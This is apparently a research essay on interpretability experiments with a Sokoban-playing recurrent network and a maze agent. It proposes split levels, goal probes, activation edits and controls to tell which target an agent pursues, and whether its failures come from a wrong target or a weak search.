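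The absence of a gain from extra thinking steps is weaker evidence, because a network that already solves nearly every level has little room to improve, and one that paces at the start has already taken some extra time. The gain also depends on the stage of training. Taufeeque and colleagues found that most of it appeared within the first 70 million training steps, and that after about 200 million it levelled off on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. If thinking steps don't help on detour controls either, we can learn little about the target from their failure to help at the proxy.

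The extra thinking steps might also help simply because they fill an empty memory. To check this, the experimenter can show the agent the level with the yellow squares moved during those steps, then put them back before it acts. A gain that comes only from filling the memory would remain. If the network had used the steps to plan routes to yellow, those routes would now lead to the wrong squares, and the gain should shrink or disappear. Moving only the crosses during thinking should make little difference to a network that plans routes to yellow.

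### How habits could still pass

A network can perform better with more thinking time without comparing any plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledged that most of their evidence was consistent with both search and heuristics that refine a single plan. One simple iterative heuristic would spread a signal outwards from each yellow square over the open floor, weaken it at every step, and push boxes towards the strongest signal. More ticks would carry the signal further, so extra thinking time would help in levels with long routes.

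This rule treats a box as if it could move by itself, and a level designer can exploit that. In the layout above, the trap to the right of the box and the safe square above it are both four steps from yellow across open floor, so the signal is equally strong at both and stays equal with more time. The rule also doesn't account for the player, who needs three moves to push the box into the trap and eleven to push it onto the safe square. If extra thinking time improved the agent's performance in levels like this, that would be evidence against the heuristic.

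Levels where the agent must move the boxes in the right order would be a further control. The experimenter can place two boxes so that each has a clear route to yellow, but moving the nearer one first blocks the other. A separate signal for each box would not reveal the conflict.

A more elaborate rule could spread its signal only along legal pushes and account for the player's position and the other boxes. It would then be building routes, much as the DRC's kernels do, and would pass all these tests. The intermediate kind of planner whose weights make yellow a starting point for routes without storing it as a goal would also pass. Success on detour split levels would show that the agent works out routes to yellow, but not how it represents yellow.

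An agent relying on habits could also pass if training had already taught it the detours, which is a real risk with the Boxoban levels. Their designers made the harder sets by filtering out levels that earlier DRC networks could solve, but the unfiltered set used for training still contains some difficult ones. Its 900,000 levels may include thousands that require moving a box away from its target first, and a large set of habits could cover many of them.

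The control is to search the training levels with a solver and remove the chosen family of detours, while keeping others. Langosco and colleagues list a sufficiently diverse training environment as a precondition for goal misgeneralization, because without it agents tend to memorise action sequences that fail elsewhere. A DRC that never needed a detour in training might not learn to plan at all, which would appear in the detour controls as a low solve rate with full targets.

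The experimenter can then add the detours back in measured amounts, training one network with none of the chosen family, another with 1% and a third with 10%. Yellow and cross stay together in every network's training levels. If the proxy solve rate on detour split levels is low at 0% and climbs steeply as the examples return, the network is probably learning those detours as habits. If the rate is already high at 0%, the agent must be constructing routes it has not practised.

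## How can the pursued target be read from the hidden state?

Linear probes can decode the DRC's future box pushes from its hidden state, but decoding its target is harder. A probe for the target would still be useful, because the box-pusher's moves don't show how the network represents yellow as the place to go.

### Why ordinary levels cannot settle what a probe reads

Suppose an experimenter fits a probe to labels for the target squares in the box-pusher's training levels. Yellow and cross always coincide in those levels, so the descriptions "yellow", "cross" and "yellow with a cross" give every square the same label and therefore produce the same probe.

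Some algebra shows what such a probe does on a split level. Let u be the change that yellow makes to the activations at a square, let v be the change that a cross makes, and assume that the two simply add up. If w is the probe's vector of weights, a full target raises the probe's score by

w · (u + v) = w · u + w · v

A lone yellow square raises the probe's score by w · u and a lone cross raises it by w · v. The training data constrain only the sum of the two, so the fitting method determines how it is divided. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues fitted their probes with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose yellow raises one channel by 3 and a cross raises another by 1. The smallest weights that give a full target a score of 3 are then 1 on the yellow channel and 0 on the other. The probe would respond to lone yellow squares and ignore lone crosses.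 But a later layer of the network could multiply the cross channel by a large weight and send every box to a cross. The probe would therefore detect the larger signal, which may not be the one that steers the agent.

Methods that use no labels have the same problem. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few recurring features. One feature matched the target squares with an F1 score of 98.0%, compared with 97.8% for the best single channel. In the box-pusher's training levels, yellow and cross would always appear together, so an autoencoder would probably merge them into one "target" feature.

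### Levels and labels that separate yellow from cross

An experimenter can fit the probe on ordinary levels and test it on split ones, preferably many times, with different penalties and different samples of levels. If some probes point to yellow and others to the cross, the ordinary levels did not determine the result. If they all point to yellow, the network probably encodes yellow more strongly, but that doesn't establish what the agent pursues.

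Competing probes could also be trained on the split levels themselves, one for "yellow" and one for "cross". This would make it clear what each probe reads, but both would probably succeed. The DRC feeds the encoded board into every layer at every tick, so both features can appear in the hidden state whether or not the agent uses them.

The agent's behaviour provides a more useful label. The experimenter runs each level to the end, records where the boxes stop, and trains a probe to predict those squares from earlier activations. However, Sokoban levels have as many targets as boxes, so an agent that succeeds at the proxy fills every yellow square. "Yellow" and "where a box will stop" then label the same squares, and the probe's accuracy again can't show which of the two it detects.

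Spare squares solve this. If a level has four boxes, six yellow squares and six crosses, at least two yellow squares stay empty. Suppose the agent puts all four boxes on yellow. A probe that marks every yellow square finds all four filled ones (a recall of 1), but only four of its six marks are correct (a precision of 4/6). Its F1 score is

2 · (4/6) · 1 / (4/6 + 1) = 80%

A score above 80% would therefore require information about which yellow squares the agent will use. Bush and colleagues show examples of their agent planning successfully on boards with extra boxes and targets. Extra targets are a different change, though, so the control levels should have the same number of them.

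### Seeing a target, going to it and planning toward it

A successful goal probe could be detecting that the network represents a square as a target, that the agent will put a box there, or that the network is planning a route to it. These usually occur together, but not always. For example, the network might represent a spare yellow square as a target even though no box will ever reach it. An agent acting on habit might also push a box onto yellow without having planned a route.

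A network can also plan toward a square and then stop planning toward it. In one level that Bush and colleagues built, one box could reach only one target. For the first three ticks, the decoded plan sent both this box and another to that target. Over the next two ticks, the plan for the other box changed to a different target.

The DRC's eight object-marking channels, which Taufeeque and colleagues call entity channels, respond mainly to target squares. To check their channel labels, the researchers used linear regression to predict each channel's activity from 17 features, including five visible on the board, such as empty targets, and twelve describing future moves. The predictions for the entity channels had an average correlation of 76.7% with the real activity, the highest of any channel group.

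With the five visible features alone, the correlation was still 70.7% for the entity channels but fell from 66.4% to 20.8% for the box-movement channels. (The paper's text puts this baseline below 20% for all channels, but its table contradicts that.) The entity channels therefore seem to mostly copy the board, while the box-movement channels hold information that is not on it.

Entity channels and path channels overlap somewhat. The channel that scored 97.8% for targets in the 2024 study is listed among the path channels in the 2025 paper. According to that paper, it responds positively to targets and more weakly, with the opposite sign, to squares that boxes will cross. One entity channel also responds to boxes and to the agent's future positions. Taufeeque and colleagues report that removing this channel changed the outcome of 18 out of 20 levels. A probe that reads "target" from such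 channels may therefore also be reading part of the plan.

To find out what the box-pusher registers as a target, an experimenter could identify the channels that mark full targets in ordinary levels, then read those channels in the same way when the agent is shown lone yellow squares, lone crosses and squares of an unfamiliar colour. Spare squares are best for this, and the channels should be read after the first tick, when the network has had little time to plan.

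Before the agent moves, the experimenter has to use the probe to predict which of several yellow squares will receive a box, and then compare the prediction with what happens.

To test whether the network is planning toward yellow, the experimenter can give it thinking steps and check whether route segments grow backwards from the yellow squares. Moving a yellow square during those steps should make the segments fade at the old position and start at the new one. Bush and colleagues found that their network forms box plans even on boards with the player removed. No box can move on such a board, so a route that still runs to a yellow square can't be a correct forecast of behaviour and would be evidence that the network builds plans toward yellow.

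The DRC seems to plan toward more targets than it uses. In their informal notes on the channels, Taufeeque and colleagues say one marks "all possible paths leading to targets". But researchers have trained and tested these probes on levels with ordinary targets, so we can't tell from the results which feature of a target the routes start from.

Recent work on other agents has a similar gap. For example, the map that Arghal and colleagues decoded from a language model can show the model's estimate of where things are, but not which of them it is heading for.

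### The weak next-target probe

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to read the DRC's current target directly. Their next-target probe predicts 1 for the target that will receive the next box and 0 for every other square. They trained it on hard levels, leaving out the first five steps of each episode because the plan is still forming. As with their other probes, they tested its predictions and checked whether editing the activations changed the agent's action as intended.

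| Probe | F1 score | Edits that worked, on average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Agent direction | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The next-target probe is the weakest in every column, and its F1 score might overstate how well it identifies the agent's choice. A probe that marked every empty target, without distinguishing the next one, would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/k with k empty targets, so its F1 score would be 2/(k + 1). This is 40% with four empty targets, 50% with three and 67% with two. If there were about 2.7 empty targets on average, the score would be 54%.

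The hidden state contains enough information to do this, since one channel marks targets and another marks the boxes and targets that are still unsolved. But the true baseline may be lower than 54%. The DRC solves only 42.8% of hard levels without thinking steps, and once a level is lost there may be no next target, in which case every mark is a false alarm. We therefore can't tell from the published score alone how much information the probe captures about the agent's choice.

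The DRC may have no single current target, which could explain the weak result. It extends routes for several boxes in parallel, and nobody has explained what determines when it switches between them. It might represent four routes without separately recording which it will finish first. Taufeeque and colleagues found a level where the agent's behavior is consistent with this. The agent puts a box on a target, removes it, puts a second box on the same target, and repeats this indefinitely. They say such failures are rare, but an agent with a reliable record of which box belongs on which target should not get stuck like this.

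The end of the plan might also indicate the target. If a box will stop on a yellow square, the last push starts from the square next to it. The path channels are therefore active beside the target, and the target square itself may hold little information about which target was chosen. One long-term channel, for example, represents pushes to the right that end on a target, and it responds most strongly when the box is just left of the target. According to the 2025 notes, one box channel also marks the next target, though "not always".

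Finally, the probe may be poor. The direction probes read the activations at one square, which works well for arrows. If the next-target probe does the same, it would miss evidence on neighbouring squares. The channels also represent the board with an offset of up to two squares, which differs from channel to channel. Taufeeque and colleagues also note that their edits changed only the current square of the box, target or agent, which left contradictory information on other squares.

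Further probes could separate these explanations. If a probe that reads a three-by-three patch does much better, the original probe was too narrow. If probes can easily decode which target each box will end up on but not which box will arrive first, the network has several targets and no single current one. If following the decoded arrows to their end predicts the next target better than any probe placed on the target squares, the plan implies the target.

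### Following the plan to its end

A decoded plan labels each square with a direction or "never". To find a box's planned destination, the experimenter starts at the box and follows the directions from square to square until reaching one labelled "never", which is the plan's end point. The decoded plans in Bush and colleagues suit this method because they usually connect particular boxes to particular targets, often very early in an episode. They also contain fewer mistakes about the boxes' movements than about the agent's.

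In the detour level from the previous section, the box starts in row 3, column 4, with the yellow square at the right-hand end of the row and the cross at the left-hand end. A correct plan for either destination gives these readings:

| Square | Plan to yellow | Plan to the cross |
|---|---|---|
| Row 3, column 4 (the box) | up | up |
| Row 2, column 4 | right | left |
| Row 2, columns 5 and 6 | right | never |
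| Row 2, columns 3 and 2 | never | left |
| Row 2, column 7 | down | never |
| Row 2, column 1 | never | down |
| Row 3, column 7 (yellow) | never | never |
| Row 3, column 1 (cross) | never | never |

Both plans begin with the same ten-move walk to the square below the box and the same push upwards. Someone watching the agent can't tell the plans apart until its twelfth move, but the end points read from the hidden state could already differ before its first. A third possible reading is "right" at the box and "never" on the square after it. That plan ends in the trap, so it would suggest that yellow attracts the box but the network has found no workable route.

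The end point is easily misread because one wrong arrow can break the chain. If each reading is correct 95% of the time and errors are independent, the five arrows and the final "never" are all correct in 0.95⁶ ≈ 74% of cases, falling to about 34% for a route with 20 pushes. The chain can also jump from one box's route to another's where the two cross, because the box-direction label records only the next push from each square. Reading the short-term and long-term channels separately should reduce these jumps.

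The experimenter can also start at the target and check whether an arrow on a neighbouring square points into the yellow square. This needs only one correct reading, but it is weaker evidence that the agent will take a box there than a complete chain from the box. The DRC starts segments beside targets on the first time step, before it has chosen a route, so an early arrow into a square shows only that the network is building toward it. If split levels had arrows into both yellow squares and crosses at first, but complete chains only to yellow squares, both features would start routes and something later would favour yellow.

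The reading also depends on when the experimenter takes it. Bush and colleagues built levels in which a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto the near target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. When the corridor was 14 squares long, the agent needed three thinking steps to solve at least half of the levels. In their examples, the agent still planned to make that push at the third tick, but by the end of five thinking steps it planned to move the box out of the way. An end point read at the third tick would have accurately reflected the plan at that moment but poorly predicted the plan the agent settled on.

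A more serious problem is that the label "never" can reintroduce the ambiguity between yellow and cross. In ordinary levels, boxes usually stop on targets, so a direction probe can learn to predict "never" partly from channels that mark targets. On a split level, it might then predict "never" on a yellow square because the square resembles a target, even if the network plans to push the box across it. The plan would appear to end on yellow because of how the experimenter trained the probe. To avoid this, the experimenter can read the arrows from the path channels that don't also respond to targets, or include levels in which boxes have to cross yellow squares.

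### Controls

The experimenter should train the same kind of probe on the raw board, as Bush and colleagues did for their direction probes. The board probe would predict the label "yellow" perfectly, because yellow is one of its inputs, so comparing the two probes on that label can't show that yellow matters to the agent. The comparison is more useful for predicting which yellow square will receive a box. The board probe might do this fairly well just from how close each square is to a box, and the hidden-state probe has to do better than that.

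A probe on an untrained DRC, with the same architecture and random weights, tests whether the next target can be read from the hidden state without any training of the agent. Even random convolutional kernels mix information from nearby squares and carry it from tick to tick. If a probe can pick out the next target from such a network, success on the trained network need not mean that training produced a representation of the target. The random vectors in Bush and colleagues' editing experiments don't provide this control, because they were put into a trained network.

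Training a probe on shuffled labels shows how well it can score without any real connection between activations and targets. A good control moves the next-target label at random among the empty targets in the same level. A probe trained on these labels can still learn what an empty target looks like, but not which one the agent will choose. If the label were shuffled across the whole board, a probe trained on the true labels could beat the control just by recognising targets. It also helps to count how often each probe's highest-scoring empty target is the correct one. With four empty targets, guessing is right 25% of the time.

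The probe's training data should not include the test levels. Taufeeque and colleagues tuned their probes on a validation set of 20% of the timesteps from hard levels. Neighbouring timesteps share the same walls and targets, so holding out whole levels is safer. Bush and colleagues trained on 3,000 episodes from one set of levels and tested on 1,000 from another.

Even a probe that passes all these controls can rely on channels that merely correlate with what it is meant to read, as Taufeeque and colleagues found with the direction probes. A goal probe is more prone to this because a target's colour, its cross, the arrows beside it and the box that will arrive there are all correlated in ordinary levels. To check for this, the experimenter can refit the probe, leaving out one group of channels at a time. If the probe still reads yellow without the path channels but not without the entity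 channels, the reading probably comes from the network's copy of the board, not from its plan.

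## What does it show if the target can be moved by editing the network?

A probe can read "yellow" from channels that play no part in the agent's choices. To test whether the network uses that information, an experimenter has to change the supposed target inside the network, keep the board the same, and see where the agent pushes the boxes.

Editing the DRC's routes changes what the agent does, but the researchers in those experiments supplied part of the new plan. Bush and colleagues, for example, blocked the short route and wrote in the first arrow of the long one. A target edit supplies only a destination. If one representation of the destination feeds the search, the network has to compute the rest of the plan, including which side of the box to push from and which detours the walls require.

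In the one-box detour level, row 3 has a full target at its right-hand end and bare floor at its left-hand end. An experimenter could erase the target from the hidden state and write it in at the left-hand end. The correct new plan would then begin with a long walk and a push up into row 2, neither of which the edit specifies. An agent relying on habits would push the box left, into the trap.

If editing a few channels sends the agent somewhere new, the network must be getting its destination largely from those channels. Repainting the board would also redirect a competent agent, but it changes the input to the whole network, so it doesn't single out those channels.

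In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed a more ambitious version of this, in which people find the search process inside a trained system and point it at a target they choose. One commenter replied that the systems we care about probably won't perform a search that can be retargeted.

### The maze agent and its cheese

The closest experiment is in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). It used one of Langosco's maze agents, trained with the cheese always in the top right five-by-five region. The agent's network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. Like Langosco's other maze agents, it isn't recurrent.

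The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of 5,239 runs in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the agent had to choose between cheese and corner at a fork. The researchers could predict its choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese in steps, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line.

The straight-line distance should matter little to a planner, because a planner can't walk through walls. The researchers concluded that seeing cheese nearby helps trigger the pursuit of it. The evidence for this is thin, because leaving out the straight-line distance lowered the accuracy only to 81.7%, and the regression gave that distance no weight for three of twelve related networks.

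About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid. By looking at them, the researchers found 11 that track the cheese's position. They then replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in other mazes. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

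A broader measure gave a weaker result. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, the swap changed the move probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese's position was random and by 0.88% when it was the same. Swapping 11 randomly chosen channels changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively. The cheese channels therefore seem to influence the agent through more than the cheese's position.

### Redirecting the maze agent

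Next, the researchers set a single activation in one of these channels, channel 55, to +5.5. This often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze, past the real cheese. The edit didn't specify any of the turns along the way, so the agent had to find them itself.

To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and calculated

P = [π(a₀ | s₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · … · π(aₙ₋₁ | sₙ₋₁)]^(1/n)

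This is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the edited network gives to each move on the direct path to that square. In 13-by-13 mazes, it averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels with a smaller value of +1.0 in each.

These figures are probabilities of individual moves, not success rates. If the agent took each correct move on a ten-step path with probability 0.647, it would walk straight to the target in about 1.3% of attempts (0.647¹⁰), although it might still get there after wrong turns.

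The agent starts in the bottom left, and the edits worked best for target squares near its usual path to the top right. They were less effective further from that path and in larger mazes, although on average they still made the agent more likely to reach squares at any distance from the path. When the researchers copied in activity from mazes with cheese in the bottom right, the agent still usually went to the top right. Real cheese attracted the agent more strongly than any of the edits did, so the network probably has other circuits that track the cheese.

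The researchers also calculated a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with it. Subtracting this vector while the agent ran made it much less likely to turn towards the cheese at forks in 100 mazes. Adding it had no effect. The subtraction often had the same result as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Subtracting the vector therefore seems to remove the network's information about cheese at a particular place, not a general desire for cheese.

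Contrary to what the cheese result might suggest, adding a similar vector for the top right corner drew the agent there, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away. Adding the corner vector and subtracting the cheese vector at the same time produced both effects.

Mini and colleagues describe the network's goals as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". The results fit separate attractions to the cheese and the corner better than a single destination passed to a search. They don't rule out planning, since an agent could plan a path to whichever attraction is stronger. A better test of planning would compare squares the agent can head straight for with squares it can reach only by starting in the wrong direction, but the measurements don't separate the two.

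### Attempts on other agents

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a preliminary study with a more complicated game, did not find a movable target. It studied a transformer agent with about 5 million parameters that gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters in Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. Linear probes on the agent's activations predicted its current goal about as well as probes on the raw observation did. Adding the activation probes' vectors to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

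Editing the weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, and transplanted some of the changed weights into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the network, was enough for the original to match the retrained copy. The researcher interprets this as strengthening reflexes tied to particular goals, because each goal had its own weights and there was no shared place to write a new one. Being able to redirect an agent by changing a small set of weights is therefore not enough to show that it searches.

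The same post calls retargeting infeasible in Sokoban, presumably because the game has only one kind of goal. Retargeting may be infeasible for goals the DRC never learned, such as collecting boxes in a corner, but moving a familiar target to another square is much easier.

The evidence is more encouraging for an agent whose designers gave it an explicit goal. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports that the agent heads for nearby places whose learned representations resemble the goal's, even when a shorter path leads directly to the goal. When the researchers gave every position in one room the negative of the goal's representation, the agent found other paths to the goal. No one specified those paths, but the researchers changed the agent's representation of the room and left the goal where it was. They call the experiments preliminary.

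### The matching experiment on the DRC

There seems to be no published experiment that moves a target inside the DRC, so what follows is a proposal. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a slide deck by the network's researchers, lists finding a network's "true goal" as a research objective, but the experiments it shows concern routes.

The first test can use an ordinary DRC, since the experiment doesn't need a misgeneralizing agent. The box-pusher could be tested next. The experimenter picks a level with one unsolved box and a bare square that could serve as its new destination. As with split levels, a solver should confirm that the box can reach its current target and the bare square in about the same number of moves.

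The next step is to suppress the real target in the entity channels, which mostly mark targets, and write a target at the bare square. Choosing the values by hand would be error-prone because the channels mark targets in different ways. According to channel notes in *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), another version of their paper on path channels, one entity channel marks targets with negative activity and another marks the squares above and below them. Copying the values from a second run, on a copy of the board with the target painted at the new square, is safer. That run should start with an empty memory, and the experimenter should take the values after one tick, before they can contain much of a finished route.

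The agent then gets several thinking steps with the edit in place. The experimenter watches the path channels to see whether a segment starts beside the written target and grows backwards until it meets the box. Finally, the agent plays the level.

| Account | Path channels while the agent thinks | Play in the detour level |
|---|---|---|
| Planning toward a target read from the entity channels | Routes start at the written target, and those to the real one fade | The box goes up first, then to the written target |
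| Planning with the destination built into the weights | Routes still start at the real target | The box goes up first, then to the real target |
| Habits triggered by targets in the entity channels | No complete route to the written target | The box goes left, into the trap |
| Several loosely coupled influences | Segments start at both places, or only weakly | The result varies from level to level |

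The known mechanism gives some reason to expect the second row, because the encoder's kernels can start route segments without going through the entity channels. But the agent's play depends heavily on at least one entity channel.

A box that reaches the written square earns no reward, and the next picture shows it on plain floor, so the agent might push it away again. The experimenter should therefore count the first time the box reaches the square as a success, even if it doesn't stay there.

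### Keeping the edit realistic

A large edit can push activations outside the range the network normally uses, and the agent may then change course only because the edit has broken something. Mini's team chose the value +5.5 by trying different strengths on one maze. In the DRC, each entry in the output h is the product of two tanh functions, so it always lies between −1 and 1. Setting an entry to +5.5 would produce a state the network could never reach by itself.

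Modest changes can have large effects on the DRC. Taufeeque and colleagues found that multiplying the weights that update its hidden state by 1.2 let it solve a 40-by-40 level it had previously failed. When they multiplied the weights by 1.4, its plan for such a level got stuck in a loop and activity elsewhere on the board became chaotic.

Transferring values from a real run keeps each channel within its usual range, but their combination may still be unusual. The experimenter can check for this with a sham edit, which transfers values from a run with the target in its original place and should leave the plan unchanged. Another control adds random changes of the same size at the same two squares, much as Bush and colleagues did with random vectors. If the random changes also send boxes to the written square, the edit's success is only weak evidence that the network represents a target.

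### The picture keeps restoring the real target

With three layers and three ticks, the DRC receives the real target's position from the picture nine times per time step. These inputs may erase a one-time edit before a route has formed. If the edit failed for that reason, the result would show only that input from the picture overwrote it.

The obvious remedy is to repeat the edit at every tick, but then the experimenter is steering the agent continuously. One control is to stop the edit once a complete route has formed and see whether the route survives. Another is to paint over the real target in the picture, which leaves the target written by the edit as the only one in the network, so a route that starts from it can't have come from the picture.

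The experimenter can also remove the real target's influence more selectively. Because the encoder has no nonlinearity, the effect of moving a target in the picture is a separate term:

E(x + δ) = E(x) + K ∗ δ

Here x is the original picture, δ is the change that moves the target, K is the encoder's combined kernel and ∗ is convolution. Adding K ∗ δ to the input of every layer has the same effect as repainting the board, so we would learn nothing new from it. Adding it only where the encoder feeds the path channels is more informative. If this moves the plan but editing the entity channels does not, the destination enters through the weights that start routes. If only the entity-channel edit works, the search probably gets its destination from those channels.

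For the box-pusher, the experimenter could swap the yellow and cross signals at the same point. If the agent then pushed boxes to crosses by competent routes, this would show that these connections determine the destination, even if the network stores no separate description of a goal.

### One target or several influences

An edit that works half the time is hard to interpret. The network may have one target that the edit moved only partly, or several influences may guide its behavior and the edit changed only one. Mini's results look more like the second case, partly because the edits had less effect farther from the path to the corner.

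Even a planner with an explicit target can have trouble reaching a distant one, so distance alone doesn't settle this. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) studies planners that use a fixed model of the world and take their target as an input. When given a nearer target taken from recorded experience, these planners reached final goals they otherwise missed.

A good comparison is therefore a board on which the target has really moved. Suppose boxes reach a repainted target in 80% of levels when it is near and 60% when it is far. These numbers and the results for the two edited networks below are invented.

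| | Near target | Far target |
|---|---|---|
| Repainted board | 80% | 60% |
| Edit to network A | 72% | 54% |
| Edit to network B | 72% | 18% |

For network A, the edit is 90% as effective as repainting at both distances, so the drop comes from the difficulty of the levels. For network B, the edit goes from 90% as effective as repainting when the target is near to 30% when it is far away, so something the edit left unchanged must matter more at the longer distance.

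The experimenter should also vary the edit's strength and record the box's route, the agent's walking route and its next move separately. If the agent has a single target, all three should switch to the new destination at the same edit strength in most levels. If its behaviour comes from loosely coupled influences, the box's route might switch while the agent still walks towards the side of the box it needed for the old route. A sharp switch in one measure isn't enough to show a single target, because the DRC's winner-takes-all mechanism could make even a mixture of influences switch suddenly.

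### When the edit fails

An edit may fail because it missed some of the channels that carry the target. In the maze network, editing 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and real cheese worked better still. In the DRC, some target information may likewise lie outside the entity channels, in the path channels or the unlabelled ones.

To check for missed channels, the experimenter can first transfer all 96 channels from the run with the repainted board at every tick, which is almost certain to move the plan. The experimenter can then restore the original values one group at a time. If the plan still moves with only the entity channels transferred, those channels are enough. If it moves only when the unlabelled channels are included, the first edit missed part of the target.

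After a few ticks, the path channels hold the new route, so transferring them would turn the target edit back into a route edit. Once the full transfer has worked, the experimenter should leave them out and let the network rebuild the route from what remains.

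## When a planner fails, is the target wrong or the search?

A planner can fail in an unfamiliar level because it is heading for the wrong squares, or because it searches badly for a way to the right ones. The DRC often fails even on levels with ordinary targets, where nothing like a lone yellow square could mislead it. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran their network on a public collection of such Sokoban levels from outside its training set. It solved 221 of the 486 levels that fitted its training size, but only 64 of the 484 that were larger in both dimensions.

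A low score could result from either a wrong target or a faulty search. Researchers have looked more closely at a few of the network's oddities, and their findings suggest how to tell the two apart.

### A route that fades out

In the zig-zag levels, the agent must push boxes from the left side of the board to targets on the right through a series of vertical lanes. The route is long but straightforward. The DRC solved these levels up to 15 by 15, which has five lanes, but failed from 16 by 16 upwards, however many thinking steps it got. In the larger levels, it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but never found the rest of the route.

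The agent handles the boxes competently for a while and then leaves them partway along. A method that infers the target from behaviour alone could easily misidentify it as a middle lane.

The network's activations suggest a simpler explanation. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) found that activity in the path channels weakens as the kernels extend a route. On a 40-by-40 version of the level they had used to study how the network drops bad routes, the plan could not grow beyond 10 to 15 squares.

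A toy model shows why more time doesn't help. Suppose a route starts with activity 1 at the target and every extension by one square multiplies the activity by r. Once the signal has had time to arrive, the activity n squares away is

aₙ = rⁿ

If r is 0.8, the activity is about 0.11 after 10 squares and 0.04 after 15. Further ticks only repeat the same weak signal, so running the network longer would never extend the plan.

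The researchers repaired the network without retraining it. They multiplied the weights on two inputs to each layer's update by 1.2: the output of the layer below and the layer's own previous output. The network then solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25. In the toy model, r rises to 0.96, which leaves an activity of 0.54 after 15 squares and about 0.20 after 40.

For the 40-by-40 level, the main text of their 2025 paper gives a factor of 1.4, but the appendix gives 1.2. The appendix figure is more believable because the appendix also shows the plan looping and turning chaotic at 1.4. The toy model behaves similarly. Multiplying an r of 0.8 by 1.4 gives 1.12, so the signal and any stray activity both grow with every square until the network's tanh functions cap them. Nobody has measured r in the real network, which also has gates and competing channels, but in the toy model any r between about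 0.71 and 0.83 would make 1.2 safe and 1.4 too high.

The DRC's output stage only accepts boards of the training size, so for larger boards the researchers replaced it with a small probe that reads the next move from the hidden state. On medium-difficulty levels, the probe chose the same move as the original output stage only 77.9% of the time, so some failures on larger boards could come from the probe misreading a good plan. But the probe worked on 15-by-15 zig-zags and, with scaled weights, on 25-by-25 ones, so it can't be the main reason for the failure at 16 by 16.

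### Why the repair points to the search

The scaling did not change the encoder's weights, which include the kernels that start route segments beside targets. It also gave the network no new reward or information about where boxes belong. Yet afterwards the boxes reached the ordinary targets. The network must already have had the right destinations but been unable to extend routes far enough to connect them to the boxes.

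A wrong target would have produced a different result. If the agent had been trying to bring boxes to the end of a lane, for example, stronger plan extension should have helped it do that more reliably. Ngo and colleagues use the same reasoning in their warning about better predictions.

More training on large levels might also have fixed the zig-zags, but that would have been poor evidence about their cause. Every rewarded push would have trained the network again on what counts as a target, so the training could have corrected a wrong target, a weak search or both. The CoinRun repair by Armstrong and colleagues has this limitation, since a person chose the reward for the extra training.

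Scaling could also affect which target the agent chooses. The entity channels, which mostly mark targets, also pass on their information through recurrent weights. A uniform factor keeps the recurrent signals in proportion to one another but makes them all stronger relative to the picture. This hardly matters in a zig-zag level, which has only one kind of target, but it could in a split level. If yellow started routes through the encoder while the cross acted mainly through the entity channels, scaling might favour the cross. An experimenter should first apply the factor to easy split levels and check that the boxes still go to the same kind of square.

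The reverse experiment damages the search and leaves the target in place. Taufeeque and colleagues did this by blocking the pruning of a bad route, and the resulting plan ran through a wall. Someone who saw only this failure could not have known that the target was unchanged.

### The longer route that won

The second case is harder to classify. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a 13-step route and a 7-step route lead to the same target. They wrote both routes into the starting hidden state, leaving out only the last two squares of each. The network completed both routes and kept the longer one. When they left out the last three squares of the longer route and the last two of the shorter, the network kept the shorter one.

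Training had given the network a reason to prefer the short route. Each step cost 0.1, and the training procedure discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.97 per step. Suppose each step of the route takes one move and the last push earns 1 for the box and 10 for finishing the level. A route of n steps is then worth

G(n) = 11 · 0.97ⁿ⁻¹ − 0.1 · (1 − 0.97ⁿ) / 0.03

This gives about 8.5 for the 7-step route and 6.5 for the 13-step route, so the network kept a route worth roughly two points less.

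The researchers' description suggests a wrong objective. They compare the strength of the path activations to a value function, because it decides which route survives, and they say that this learned value differs from the training reward "in benign ways". In their account, the network keeps whichever route connects to the target first, and the learned value doesn't reflect a plan's length. When the network plans from scratch, the shorter route usually connects first because it has fewer squares to fill. Connecting first would then be a proxy for being short, and the edited starting state separated the two, as a split level separates yellow from cross.

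The network also seems to have information about length that it doesn't use to choose between routes. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that a probe on the network's activity, averaged over the board, explained at least 95% of the variation in the critic's reward estimate. They suspect the probe works by counting the squares the agent will step on. If so, the hidden state contains a measure of length.

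Breadth-first search illustrates the case for a search bias. It explores every square one move away, then every square two moves away, and so on, and stops when it first reaches the destination. This finds a shortest route without comparing lengths. But if someone filled in all but the last two squares of a short route and a long one beforehand, both would reach the destination in the same round, and the algorithm might return the longer one. It would make this mistake because it relies on starting from the beginning, as the DRC apparently does too, and not because its goal had changed to finding long routes.

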